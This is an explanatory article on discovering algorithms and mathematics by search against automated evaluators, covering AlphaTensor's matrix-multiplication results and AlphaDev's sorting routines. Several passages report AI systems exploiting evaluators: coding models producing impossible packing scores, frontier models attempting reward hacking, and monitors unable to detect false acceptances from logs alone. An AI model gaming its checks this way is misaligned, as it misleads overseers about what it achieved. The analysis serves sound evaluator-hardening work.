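# Algorithm and mathematics discovery by search against programmatic evaluators

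## What it means to search against an evaluator

Search against a programmatic evaluator is a way of discovering algorithms and mathematical objects by computer. One part of the system proposes candidates, which may be programs, mathematical constructions or sequences of moves. Another program, the evaluator, checks each candidate and returns a score. The search keeps the candidates that scored well, proposes variations on them and repeats the process, usually for many thousands of rounds and without anyone inspecting individual candidates. Since 2022 such systems, many of them from Google DeepMind, have found constructions and algorithms that no mathematician or engineer had found before. They have also produced worthless candidates that scored well only because of mistakes in the evaluator.

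### Propose, score, select, repeat

Hill-climbing is the simplest version of this search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The goal is to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or closed loops of four edges. A graph's score is its number of edges minus a penalty for every such triangle or loop. The search starts with a random graph and adds or removes one edge at a time, keeping a change only if it raises the score. It stops when no single change helps, often at a graph that scores much lower than others it hasn't reached.

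Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates instead of one. In the recent systems, the candidates are programs and a large language model alters them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. Each round, the system picks a few high-scoring programs from the population, pastes them into a prompt in ascending order of score and has the model write the next one in the series. It then runs the new program and discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or returns something invalid. Otherwise, the program joins the population with its score and may be picked for later prompts. To keep the descendants of one early success from taking over, the system maintains several separate populations and only occasionally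 copies a good program from one to another.

The search does not train the language model, which can be wrong most of the time because the evaluator discards its failures. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), a summary for lay readers, presents the evaluator as the guard against the model's hallucinations.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Adding tree search lets the program explore many possible continuations before committing to a move. A neural network steers the search towards promising continuations, and the results then help train the network. DeepMind developed this combination for board games. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) applied it to mathematics by recasting the problem as a single-player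 game. This method stores the experience of earlier rounds in the network's weights, whereas evolutionary search stores it as a collection of programs that a person can read. In both, the score is the only feedback the search receives on whether it is doing well.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

The method suits problems that Romera-Paredes and colleagues call "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". Complexity theory makes this idea precise. *The Complexity of Finding Additional Solutions* (2026) describes efficiently verifiable search as the class of problems in which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though there may be no known efficient way to find one. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

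A puzzle that Henry Dudeney posed more than a century ago is a good small example. The goal is to select as many points as possible from an n by n grid so that no three lie on one straight line, at any slope. Each row can hold at most two selected points, so the upper limit is 2n. *Three methods, one problem* (2025) shows a 20-point solution that reaches this limit on a 10 by 10 grid.

To check such a solution, go through the points three at a time. Three points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃) lie on a line exactly when

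(x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) = (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁).

Twenty points contain 1,140 triples, and the test uses only whole numbers, so there is no rounding error. Finding the solution is harder, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 points out of 100.

The gap between the work of finding a solution and the work of checking it widens quickly. In *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem*, Prellberg (2026) placed 120 points on a 60 by 60 grid with no three in a line. The search ran 384 copies of a solver in parallel on a machine with 192 processor cores, and considered only patterns with rotational symmetry. Anyone can check the answer in seconds without running or trusting the solver. On grids of side 61 and 62, the same method found nothing in 10⁷ seconds (nearly four months).

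That failure does not prove that no solution exists, because a check only covers the candidates a search has found. We know that 120 points is the best possible on the 60 by 60 grid only because of the separate argument about rows. Whether solutions exist for large grids remains open, and according to *No-(k+1)-in-line problem for k ≥ 3* (2026), the best general construction guarantees only about 1.5n points. *Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry* (2026) applies tree search to the puzzle in the hope of raising that lower bound.

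A search needs an evaluator that is easy to run and also shows which candidates are closer to a solution. An evaluator that answers only yes or no would reject nearly every set of 122 points on the 61 by 61 grid without showing which ones came close. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore ask for a score that measures degrees of improvement. One could score a set by its number of points minus the number of triples that lie on a line. But adding a point that creates exactly one such triple leaves this score unchanged, so the search may settle on sets that break the rule. A careful designer therefore runs the exact check again at the end.

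### Scoring the outcome and nothing else

The check on the grid scores only the finished set of points, so a set gets the same score whether it came from an algebraic formula, a brute-force search or a lucky guess. This is outcome-only scoring, where the evaluator scores a candidate's result regardless of how it was produced.

Much of the method's power comes from ignoring whether a solution looks conventional. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move now known as Move 37. It placed a stone on the fifth line in a way that players are taught to do only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind recalled that some onlookers suspected the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. If the training reward had included points for orthodox style, it would have discouraged such a move.

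In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) tell this story alongside 25 others, many of them much less flattering, and argue that the same optimisation process produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits. This seems right, because a brilliant new method and an unnoticed loophole are both unexpected routes to a high score, and a score based only on outcomes does not distinguish between them.

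Reward hacking means obtaining reward in an effective way that the designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the reward, where the candidate follows scoring rules that are wrong, from flaws in the environment, where the rules are reasonable but a bug lets the candidate bypass them. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, but the distinction is still useful for repairs because rewriting a formula and sealing off a program are different jobs.

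*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguishes a proxy reward, which the system optimises, from the true reward, which the designers care about. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If every possible policy is allowed, including partly random ones, this condition holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for limited collections of policies, so whether a useful proxy can be unhackable depends on which policies the search can reach.

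### Where the accepted and the wanted part company

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes evaluator errors in terms of sets. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains language models on automatically checked answers.) The acceptance set A contains every candidate the evaluator passes, and G contains the candidates that are actually correct. The paper assumes that the evaluator never rejects a correct candidate, so G lies inside A. The rest of A is H, the set of incorrect candidates that pass. Passing a member of H is a false acceptance, and a candidate that scores well this way is an evaluator exploit. The training objective is the probability of producing a candidate in A, so it has the same value whether the accepted candidates come from G or H.

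The grid puzzle shows how a small omission in the checker can let H take over a search. Suppose the checker inspects only rows, columns and 45-degree diagonals. Number the columns and rows of the 61 by 61 grid from 0 to 60, and in each column x put points at heights 2x and 2x + 1, modulo 61. This gives 122 points, with exactly two in every row and column and at most two on any 45-degree diagonal, so the checker gives the highest possible score, which four months of honest searching failed to reach. But the set is not a valid solution, because 31 of its points lie on a single straight line.

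The search in that example doesn't need to read the checker's code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) makes the same point about training, where repeated reward feedback is enough to produce a false acceptance. Drawing many candidates makes finding an exploit more likely. If one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit, a run that draws a million independent candidates has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding none. Selection then favors exploits because their scores may have no upper limit, unlike those of genuine candidates.

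*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports an exploit of the evaluator in a packing problem. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634, and the sum can never exceed about 2.88 because the circles' total area cannot exceed the square's. In runs with OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex and no defence against exploits, the top recorded score was above 10¹⁰. A candidate with such a score can be chosen as a parent far more often than the others, and its descendants then spread through the population.

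When a second model reviewed the candidates, it flagged roughly 8 to 17 percent of those from gpt-5.2-codex and none from a cheaper model. The exact rates are uncertain, because they come from two runs per setting on one problem and a language model did the flagging. The difference between the two models is more believable, because the cheaper model's unreviewed runs produced no impossible scores either. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of frontier coding models on hard software tasks, found that nearly every model tested attempted to hack its reward even in a hardened environment. When a language model writes the candidates, it can look for loopholes deliberately, so the search doesn't have to find them by chance.

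*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of evaluator errors in language-model training and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one reviewed experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. When a false acceptance occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A low error rate is even less reassuring in a discovery search. Training responds to average reward, whereas a discovery search keeps the highest-scoring candidate it has seen, so one exploit is enough to rank first.

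The search's own records can't settle whether this has happened either. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a situation in which every accepted candidate is correct with one in which some are not. If the evaluator returns the same scores in both, the complete log of the run looks the same in both, so no monitor that reads only the log can tell them apart. Put this way, the theorem is close to a tautology, but it is useful because it shows that detection needs information from outside the evaluator. In the circle problem, that information was elementary geometry. Elsewhere it may come from a human reader or a hidden score from tests that the search never sees.

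A better evaluator can also remove the opportunity to exploit it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. A checker that tested only the labels rewarded models for listing the examples one by one, and the gap between score and real success kept growing during training. A stricter checker renamed the objects before testing, so that a true rule still worked but a list did not, and the gap stayed near zero. Where no single strict check is available, designers can require a candidate to pass several loose ones, which shrinks the acceptance set to their intersection. *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (2026) gives the example of molecule design, with separate checks on the bonds, the connections between atoms and the three-dimensional shape.

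### Proof, test and stopwatch

How far A extends beyond G depends a good deal on the kind of check. The tightest kind is exact verification of a certificate, an object that a finite, exact computation can completely prove correct. The list of 120 grid points is a certificate. If the checking program is right, A and G coincide, so there is nothing to exploit.

The remaining danger is that the program checks the wrong statement. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement but cannot certify that the statement expresses the intended problem. One audit they cite reported 4,833 issues in five formal-proof benchmarks, including statements that were vacuously true. For points on a grid, the whole requirement is one equation, so a reader can check the statement at a glance.

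Many candidates are programs meant to work on every input, and a certificate for such a program often can't be obtained. Evaluators usually run the program on sample inputs instead and compare the outputs with known answers or with those of a reference implementation, a trusted and usually slower program for the same task. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs; at a billion tests a second, testing them all would take more than 500 years. The evaluator therefore tests only a small sample, and A contains every program that is right on that sample. Gupta and Joshi report that on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests in 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled.

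A program's measured speed depends on the machine, on what else the machine is doing and sometimes on chance. Prellberg's solver is an extreme case. By Prellberg's fit, a single run on the 44 by 44 grid typically takes about forty hours, but the fastest of 384 runs that differ only in their random seed takes seven minutes on average. Most programs vary far less, but still enough that a search that keeps the program with the fastest recorded time selects partly for luck.

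Timing also depends on the harness, the code that feeds inputs to a candidate, runs it, compares its outputs and times it. The harness measures only the time between starting and stopping the clock, which may not include all the work. Because a fast program can return wrong answers, an evaluator of speed must also test correctness. A flaw in either the timing or the correctness test is enough to make an exploit possible.

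Searches that have produced lasting results use the same loop and the same outcome-only scoring as searches that have produced exploits. The difference comes from properties of the evaluator, which have to be identified case by case.

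## AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication checked by exact arithmetic

In October 2022, DeepMind published AlphaTensor, the system that plays the single-player game mentioned above. It searches for ways to multiply two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible. Neural networks and scientific software multiply matrices constantly, so mathematicians have looked for shortcuts for more than fifty years. The problem also has an unusually good evaluator, because checking a finite list of whole-number equations shows whether a candidate is correct for all possible inputs.

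### Strassen's seven multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B computes each entry of the product C from one row of A and one column of B. The top-left entry, for example, is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, write out the seven products, which this table rearranges:

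| Product | Factor from A | Factor from B | Where it goes in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | a₁₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ + b₂₂ | +c₁₁, +c₂₂ |
| m₂ | a₂₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ | +c₂₁, −c₂₂ |
| m₃ | a₁₁ | b₁₂ − b₂₂ | +c₁₂, +c₂₂ |
| m₄ | a₂₂ | b₂₁ − b₁₁ | +c₁₁, +c₂₁ |
| m₅ | a₁₁ + a₁₂ | b₂₂ | −c₁₁, +c₁₂ |
| m₆ | a₂₁ − a₁₁ | b₁₁ + b₁₂ | +c₂₂ |
| m₇ | a₁₂ − a₂₂ | b₂₁ + b₂₂ | +c₁₁ |

For instance, m₃ + m₅ gives c₁₂, because a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ simplifies to a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

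Strassen's method saves one multiplication in eight, and the saving compounds when the method is applied recursively. The entries can themselves be matrices because the method never swaps the order of an a and a b. One can cut each large matrix into four blocks, multiply with seven block products instead of eight, and compute each block product the same way. Two levels of recursion reduce the multiplications for 4×4 matrices from 64 to 49. For N×N matrices, the work grows as N to the power 2.807 instead of N cubed.

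### Checking every input with 64 equations

Each row of the table can be written as three lists of coefficients. If we number the entries of each matrix from 1 to 4, row by row, then m₅ becomes u = (1, 1, 0, 0), v = (0, 0, 0, 1) and w = (−1, 1, 0, 0). The products uᵢvⱼwₖ, which take one number from each list, form a 4×4×4 array called a rank-one tensor.

The task itself is also a 4×4×4 array, T. Its entry Tᵢⱼₖ is 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ belongs in cₖ and 0 otherwise, which gives 8 ones and 56 zeros. A method with R multiplications is correct exactly when its R rank-one tensors add up to T:

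u⁽¹⁾ᵢv⁽¹⁾ⱼw⁽¹⁾ₖ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾ᵢv⁽ᴿ⁾ⱼw⁽ᴿ⁾ₖ = Tᵢⱼₖ, for every i, j and k.

These are the Brent equations. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) states them for matrices of any shape. For 2×2 matrices there are 4×4×4 = 64 of them. One equation requires the coefficient of a₁₁b₂₂ in c₁₁ to be 0. Three of Strassen's products contain both a₁₁ and b₂₂: m₁ contributes +1 to c₁₁, m₅ contributes −1, and m₃ is not used in c₁₁, so the total is 0.

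A method that passes all 64 equations is correct for all inputs. The method's formula for cₖ and the true formula are both sums of products aᵢbⱼ, each multiplied by a coefficient. If the coefficients agree, the formulas are identical and give the same answer for any inputs. A wrong coefficient on aᵢbⱼ would give a wrong answer when aᵢ and bⱼ are 1 and all other entries are 0.

For 4×4 matrices each list has 16 numbers, so there are 16×16×16 = 4,096 equations. Checking a candidate with 47 multiplications means adding about 190,000 small products, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The list of coefficients is therefore a certificate. A wrong candidate could pass only if the checking program had a bug or T contained a mistake.

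Finding the list is much harder. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it, so the rank of T is the smallest possible number of multiplications. Efficient methods for computing the rank of a matrix have existed for centuries, but computing the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The 2×2 case is one of the few that mathematicians have settled. Hopcroft and Kerr, and separately Winograd, proved in 1971 that seven multiplications are necessary (Tomar, 2026, *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*).

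### TensorGame

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search into a game called TensorGame. The board is a three-dimensional array that starts equal to T. On each move, the player chooses three lists u, v and w and subtracts their rank-one tensor from the board. The player wins when every entry on the board is zero. This also checks correctness, because if the board is zero after R moves, the subtracted tensors must add up to T and therefore give a correct algorithm with R multiplications.

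Fawzi and colleagues restricted the numbers in the lists to a small fixed set, which for ordinary arithmetic was −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. They also ran the game modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and where 1 + 1 = 0. Working in whole numbers avoids rounding, so the check can require exactly zero instead of a value close to it.

Some tensors can be approximated with fewer terms than their rank. These approximations can get arbitrarily close to the tensor but never equal it, and some of their coefficients grow without limit as the error shrinks. Multiplying a 2×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix takes 11 multiplications, but 10 terms are enough to approximate the tensor. In a side experiment, Fawzi and colleagues changed the rules to accept such approximations, and AlphaTensor found several with 10 terms. An evaluator that tolerated small errors and allowed large coefficients could therefore have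 reported 10 multiplications for a product that needs 11.

Each move subtracts one point, so a game that reaches the zero board in R moves scores −R. If the board is not zero after 125 moves, the game stops and the player receives an extra penalty based on an upper bound on the rank of the remaining array. This bound is the sum of the matrix ranks of the array's two-dimensional slices. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices, so that many rank-one terms are always enough to clear the board. For the starting board of 4×4 multiplication, each of the 16 slices has rank 4, so the bound is 64, the number of multiplications in the schoolbook method.

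With this penalty, an unfinished game always scores worse than a finished one, because it loses 125 points plus the penalty, while a finished game loses at most 125. The penalty also measures partial progress. Without it, a board with one term left to remove would score the same as a board with many left. The bound is crude and may misrank some unfinished boards, but this can only make the search less efficient, since an unfinished game never counts as an algorithm.

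### How AlphaTensor plays

AlphaTensor adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which pairs a neural network with tree search. For 4×4 matrices modulo 2, a move sets 48 bits, so there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go. The tree search can't list them all, so it considers only a sample that the network proposes.

Two additions made a large difference. Decomposing a tensor is hard, but building one from random pieces is easy, so Fawzi and colleagues generated five million tensors with known decompositions for the network to imitate. They also rewrote T in 100,000 other coordinate systems. Each version has the same rank, and a decomposition of any of them converts back into a decomposition of T. In ordinary arithmetic, the full system found 4×4 algorithms with 49 multiplications. Fawzi and colleagues report that it reached only 58 without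 the changes of coordinates, and that without the generated tensors it never improved on the schoolbook method's 64.

One network learned all the matrix shapes up to 5×5 together, which improved its results. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications, while a version trained only on that case got no lower than 49. Training took about a week, with 64 cores of Google's TPU chips updating the network and 1,600 processes playing games.

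### What it found

The 47-multiplication algorithm was the headline result, the first improvement on two levels of Strassen's method since 1969. Applied recursively, it lowers the exponent from about 2.807 to under 2.778. The evaluator's check was exact, but the algorithm works only modulo 2, where the 4,096 equations have to hold only up to even numbers, so a sum of 3 counts as 1 and a sum of 2 counts as 0. Fawzi and colleagues used a logic solver to check whether changing some of the 1s to −1s would make the algorithm valid for ordinary numbers, and the solver proved that no such change works. Other algorithms with 47 multiplications might still exist for ordinary numbers, but AlphaTensor found none below 49.

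Some of AlphaTensor's records hold for ordinary numbers. Its paper gives an algorithm that multiplies a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix using 76 multiplications; the previous best was 80. All the algorithm's coefficients are whole numbers, so it works in any number system where one can add and multiply, including when the matrix entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix.

Fawzi and colleagues then combined small algorithms into larger ones and improved the record for more than 70 sizes with dimensions up to 12. To multiply 9×9 matrices, for example, they took a 15-multiplication algorithm for a 2×3 matrix times a 3×3 matrix and replaced the matrix entries with blocks. After padding with zeros, six of the 15 block products need 23 multiplications each and nine need 40 each, for a total of 498. A person or a simple program can do this assembly, and the result again satisfies the Brent equations.

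Before 2022, the only known algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications was Strassen's method applied twice. AlphaTensor found at least 14,235 more, none equivalent to another or to Strassen's under the standard symmetries of the problem. Fawzi and colleagues proved this by calculating quantities that those symmetries leave unchanged and showing that they differed between algorithms. For 2×2 matrices, by contrast, every algorithm with seven multiplications is equivalent to Strassen's.

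In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is the negative of the one mirrored across the diagonal. AlphaTensor found short algorithms for multiplying such a matrix by a list of n numbers when n was 3, 4, 5 or 6. Checking the equations could certify only these small cases, but the researchers spotted a pattern in the algorithms and proved that it works for every n. The general algorithm uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as earlier methods.

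### From counting multiplications to timing them

The number of multiplications is a poor guide to speed on real hardware. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication*, point out that Strassen's method uses one fewer multiplication than the schoolbook method (7 instead of 8) but 14 more additions (18 instead of 4). For n × n matrices, they put the total work at about 7n^2.807 for Strassen's method and 2n^3 for the schoolbook method. By those estimates, Strassen's method does less arithmetic only when n exceeds roughly 670, and even then memory traffic may cancel the gain.

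Fawzi and colleagues therefore trained a version of AlphaTensor to find algorithms that run fast on two chips, Nvidia's V100 graphics processor and Google's TPU v2. The task was to multiply 8,192×8,192 matrices, each divided into 16 blocks. AlphaTensor decided how to combine the blocks, and the chip's standard routine multiplied them. AlphaTensor still lost a point for each move, but it now earned a bonus for speed if the game ended with a zero board. Incorrect algorithms were never timed, so they could not earn the bonus.

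The bonus depended on how the candidate's running time compared with that of Strassen's method applied twice. With the settings in the AlphaTensor paper's supplement, running 20 percent faster than this baseline raised the reward as much as saving one multiplication.

When the researchers timed one algorithm repeatedly on graphics processors, its estimated advantage over the baseline ranged from 4 to 11.6 percent, mainly because the processors change their own clock speed. So they timed the baseline immediately after the candidate, calculated the ratio of the two times, and took the median of four such ratios. They timed the most promising candidates on up to 17 machines.

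The researchers also had to account for the software library, JAX, which returns control before a calculation has finished. In a simple timing loop, several multiplications might overlap and distort the result. To prevent this, they made each of six multiplications depend on the previous one and stopped timing only when the last was complete.

The published figures are medians over 200 runs, with the V100's clock speed fixed. In a supplementary test of 1,000 runs on the TPU, AlphaTensor's algorithm was 10.3 percent faster than the standard routine at the matrix size it was trained for, compared with 6.6 percent for Strassen's method applied twice. AlphaTensor's algorithm used the same number of multiplications as Strassen's method and more additions, but the compiler could merge its operations more efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one of the two chips did less well on the other.

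The measured times exclude moving data to and from the chip, splitting the matrices into blocks and assembling the result. Fawzi and colleagues argue that the splitting and assembling would take almost no time in a custom implementation. That seems reasonable, but a user without such an implementation probably won't get the full gain.

The equations also do not cover rounding. They guarantee the right answer in exact arithmetic, but these chips round at every step, and Dumas and colleagues note that fast methods tend to be less accurate. One standard factor in the error bound is 144 for Strassen's method applied twice, and ranges from 136 to 1,046 among AlphaTensor's 49-multiplication algorithms. The reward had no term for accuracy, so the search did not favour algorithms with a lower factor.

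### What happened to the records

Within the month, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) beat one of AlphaTensor's records. In *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5} is still not the end*, they multiplied 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor. (The letters in the title are the initials of the 13 people who wrote the AlphaTensor paper.) They started from AlphaTensor's own algorithm and altered it step by step until one multiplication became unnecessary.

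Their technique is a random walk among correct algorithms. Suppose two terms share a factor, as in A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′, where ⊗ joins the three lists of a rank-one tensor. One can rewrite the pair as

A⊗(B + B′)⊗C + A⊗B′⊗(C′ − C),

which has the same sum. Kauers and Moosbauer call this a flip. Most flips achieve nothing by themselves, but occasionally one produces two terms that share two factors, and these merge into a single term. The flip graph is the network of all algorithms that such steps connect.

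AlphaTensor has no algorithm until its board reaches zero, and most of its effort goes into getting there. A flip-graph search starts from a correct algorithm, such as the schoolbook one, and every step keeps it correct, so the score is the number of terms. Later versions add a step that temporarily increases this number to escape dead ends. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2*, proved that flips and this extra step can lead from any algorithm modulo 2 to any other.

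Their program started from the 64-multiplication schoolbook algorithm for 4×4 matrices and rediscovered a 47-multiplication one in about 40 seconds on average, using one graphics processor. The comparison with AlphaTensor's week of training is a little unfair, because the processor is newer, the program handles only arithmetic modulo 2, and its designers knew that 47 was possible. Even so, the program reached this result without a neural network, using only the exact formulation and a way of moving between candidates that takes little computation.

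| Matrices | Arithmetic | AlphaTensor | Best known in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 47 | 47 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 96 | 93 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 76 | 73 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 76 | 76 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | ordinary | 63 | 61 |
| 9×9 by 9×9 | ordinary | 498 | 486 |

Moosbauer and Poole reached 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices by restricting the flip graph to symmetric algorithms. According to Kauers and Wood's *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms*, their algorithm works with any kind of number, so it also beats the 98 multiplications AlphaTensor needed in ordinary arithmetic. The two unbeaten entries have lasted four years. The evidence for the 76 is that Université de Lille's online catalogue of records, *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, still builds larger algorithms from it. The catalogue also lists the algorithm with 61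 multiplications.

The 9×9 record comes from Perminov, who improved 207 sizes using a laptop and a desktop computer. About a tenth of these improvements came from flip-graph search alone, and the rest came from a more efficient way of combining small algorithms into large ones. Perminov often searches modulo 2, where the search is fast, and then tries to extend each algorithm to arithmetic modulo 4, 8, 16 and so on until its coefficients can be recovered as ordinary whole numbers or fractions. Many algorithms fail at this stage, including the 47 and the 73 in the table. Perminov rechecks the survivors against the Brent equations in ordinary arithmetic, which rules out any that are correct only modulo 2.

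Other advances have used coefficients outside the fixed set that AlphaTensor allowed, a restriction that Fawzi and colleagues listed as a limitation. AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and a version now exists that requires only the ability to divide by 2. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a form that uses 204 other operations. AlphaTensor could not have represented it because its set of coefficients did not include one half.

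For 3×3 matrices, AlphaTensor only matched the 23 multiplications that Laderman had found in 1976, and in 2022 nobody knew whether fewer would do. Tomar has now proved that 23 is the minimum both modulo 2 and for algorithms with whole-number coefficients. AlphaTensor used only whole numbers, so further search could not have improved on its result. Checking Laderman's algorithm means verifying 729 equations. Proving that 22 multiplications are too few required ruling out 75,327,600 possible sets of first factors, and the proof assistant Lean checked the computation. If fractions are allowed, the minimum is unknown but lies between 19 and 23.

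## AlphaDev: sorting routines checked by tests and timed on hardware

In June 2023 DeepMind published AlphaDev, which applies AlphaTensor's combination of neural network and tree search to computer programs. It mainly targeted short routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Programs that sort long lists split them into smaller and smaller pieces and call such a routine on the smallest, so a standard library runs these routines constantly.

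### AssemblyGame

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats the search as a single-player game called AssemblyGame. On each turn, the player adds one instruction to a program in assembly language, the lowest-level language in which people normally write programs. Most instructions are of three kinds. A move copies a value between memory and a register (a storage slot inside the processor) or between registers. A comparison records which of two values is larger. A conditional move copies a value only if the latest comparison had a particular result. Routines for lists of varying length also need jumps, which skip to another part of the program.

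After each turn, the evaluator runs the program on a set of test inputs and scores its correctness by comparing the outputs with the sorted answers. The reward combines this score with a term for speed, which either penalises each added instruction or uses the program's measured running time. The network takes as input the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after the test runs, and it predicts correctness and running time separately. The search relies on the predicted time, so the researchers had to time fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs AlphaDev generated.

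The small instruction set also protects the evaluator, because a program made of moves and comparisons cannot access the clock or look up the expected answers, as some later GPU kernels did.

### Thirteen orderings

Three 32-bit numbers have far too many combinations of values to test them all, but a routine that only copies and compares numbers needs just one test for each possible ordering. The values affect such a routine only through the results of its comparisons. For example, the inputs (20, 5, 9) and (3, 1, 2) have the same ordering, so every comparison gives the same result for both and the routine rearranges them in the same way.

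Three items have 13 possible orderings, counting ties. In six, all three values are different. Another six have one tie, because there are three ways to choose the equal pair, which can be smaller or larger than the remaining item. In the last one, all three are equal. The supplement to the AlphaDev paper gives 75 orderings for four items and 541 for five. Mankowitz and colleagues ran candidates on all of them during the search, so the check is as complete as AlphaTensor's equations.

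Six items have 4,683 orderings, and testing them all slowed training considerably. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. By a classical theorem, a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts everything, so 64 tests would be enough for six items. The theorem does not hold for assembly programs, where the comparison and the moves are separate instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues give a program of 26 instructions that sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but fails on (4, 3, 2, 1). Their shortest correct routine for four items has 28 instructions, so an evaluator that tested only 0s and 1s could have reported the incorrect program as a record.

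The researchers proved that the shortcut becomes valid under an extra condition. If the latest comparison found two equal values, the source and destination of any conditional move that follows must both hold that value. The evaluator can also check this condition using only 0s and 1s. The condition may exclude some good programs, but no incorrect program passes. The researchers used it to search for routines that sort six, seven and eight items.

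Mankowitz and colleagues released their sorting routines for three to eight items and three routines for lists of varying length, with exhaustive tests of each.

### The swap move

The standard routine for three items A, B and C loads them into registers, performs three compare-and-swap steps and stores the results. Each compare-and-swap takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. With three loads and three stores, the total is 18 instructions. AlphaDev's routine has 17 because it omits an unnecessary copy.

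The first step orders B and C so that B ≤ C. The second compares A with C, puts the larger in last place and keeps the smaller, m = min(A, C). The third compares m with B and puts the smaller first and the larger in the middle.

In the standard routine, the third step begins by copying m into the register for first place. A conditional move then overwrites it with B if m ≥ B. AlphaDev leaves out the copy, so the register still holds A. If m ≥ B, the conditional move still replaces A with B. If m < B, m cannot be C, because B ≤ C, so it must be A, which is already in the register. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move and describe it as computing min(A, B) where the standard routine computes min(A, B, C).

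The shortcut depends on B ≤ C. Suppose a programmer skips the first step and applies the other two to (2, 3, 1). Then m = 1 and 2 goes into last place. Since 1 < 3, the middle is 3, and first place keeps A, which is 2. The result is (2, 3, 2), and the 1 is lost. With the copy included, the result would be (1, 3, 2), which is out of order but contains all three numbers.

In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023) translated the published fragment into a working program, but the fragment returned unsorted numbers when run by itself. A comment in DeepMind's library code explains that the second and third items must already be in order.

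The shortcut also makes the handling of ties matter. With the copy, the third step can test either m ≥ B or m > B, because equal values are interchangeable. Without the copy, testing m > B turns (2, 1, 1) into (2, 1, 2), because m equals B but first place holds a different number. That version still sorts all six orderings of three distinct numbers, so an evaluator that didn't test ties would accept it.

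### Length, running time and results

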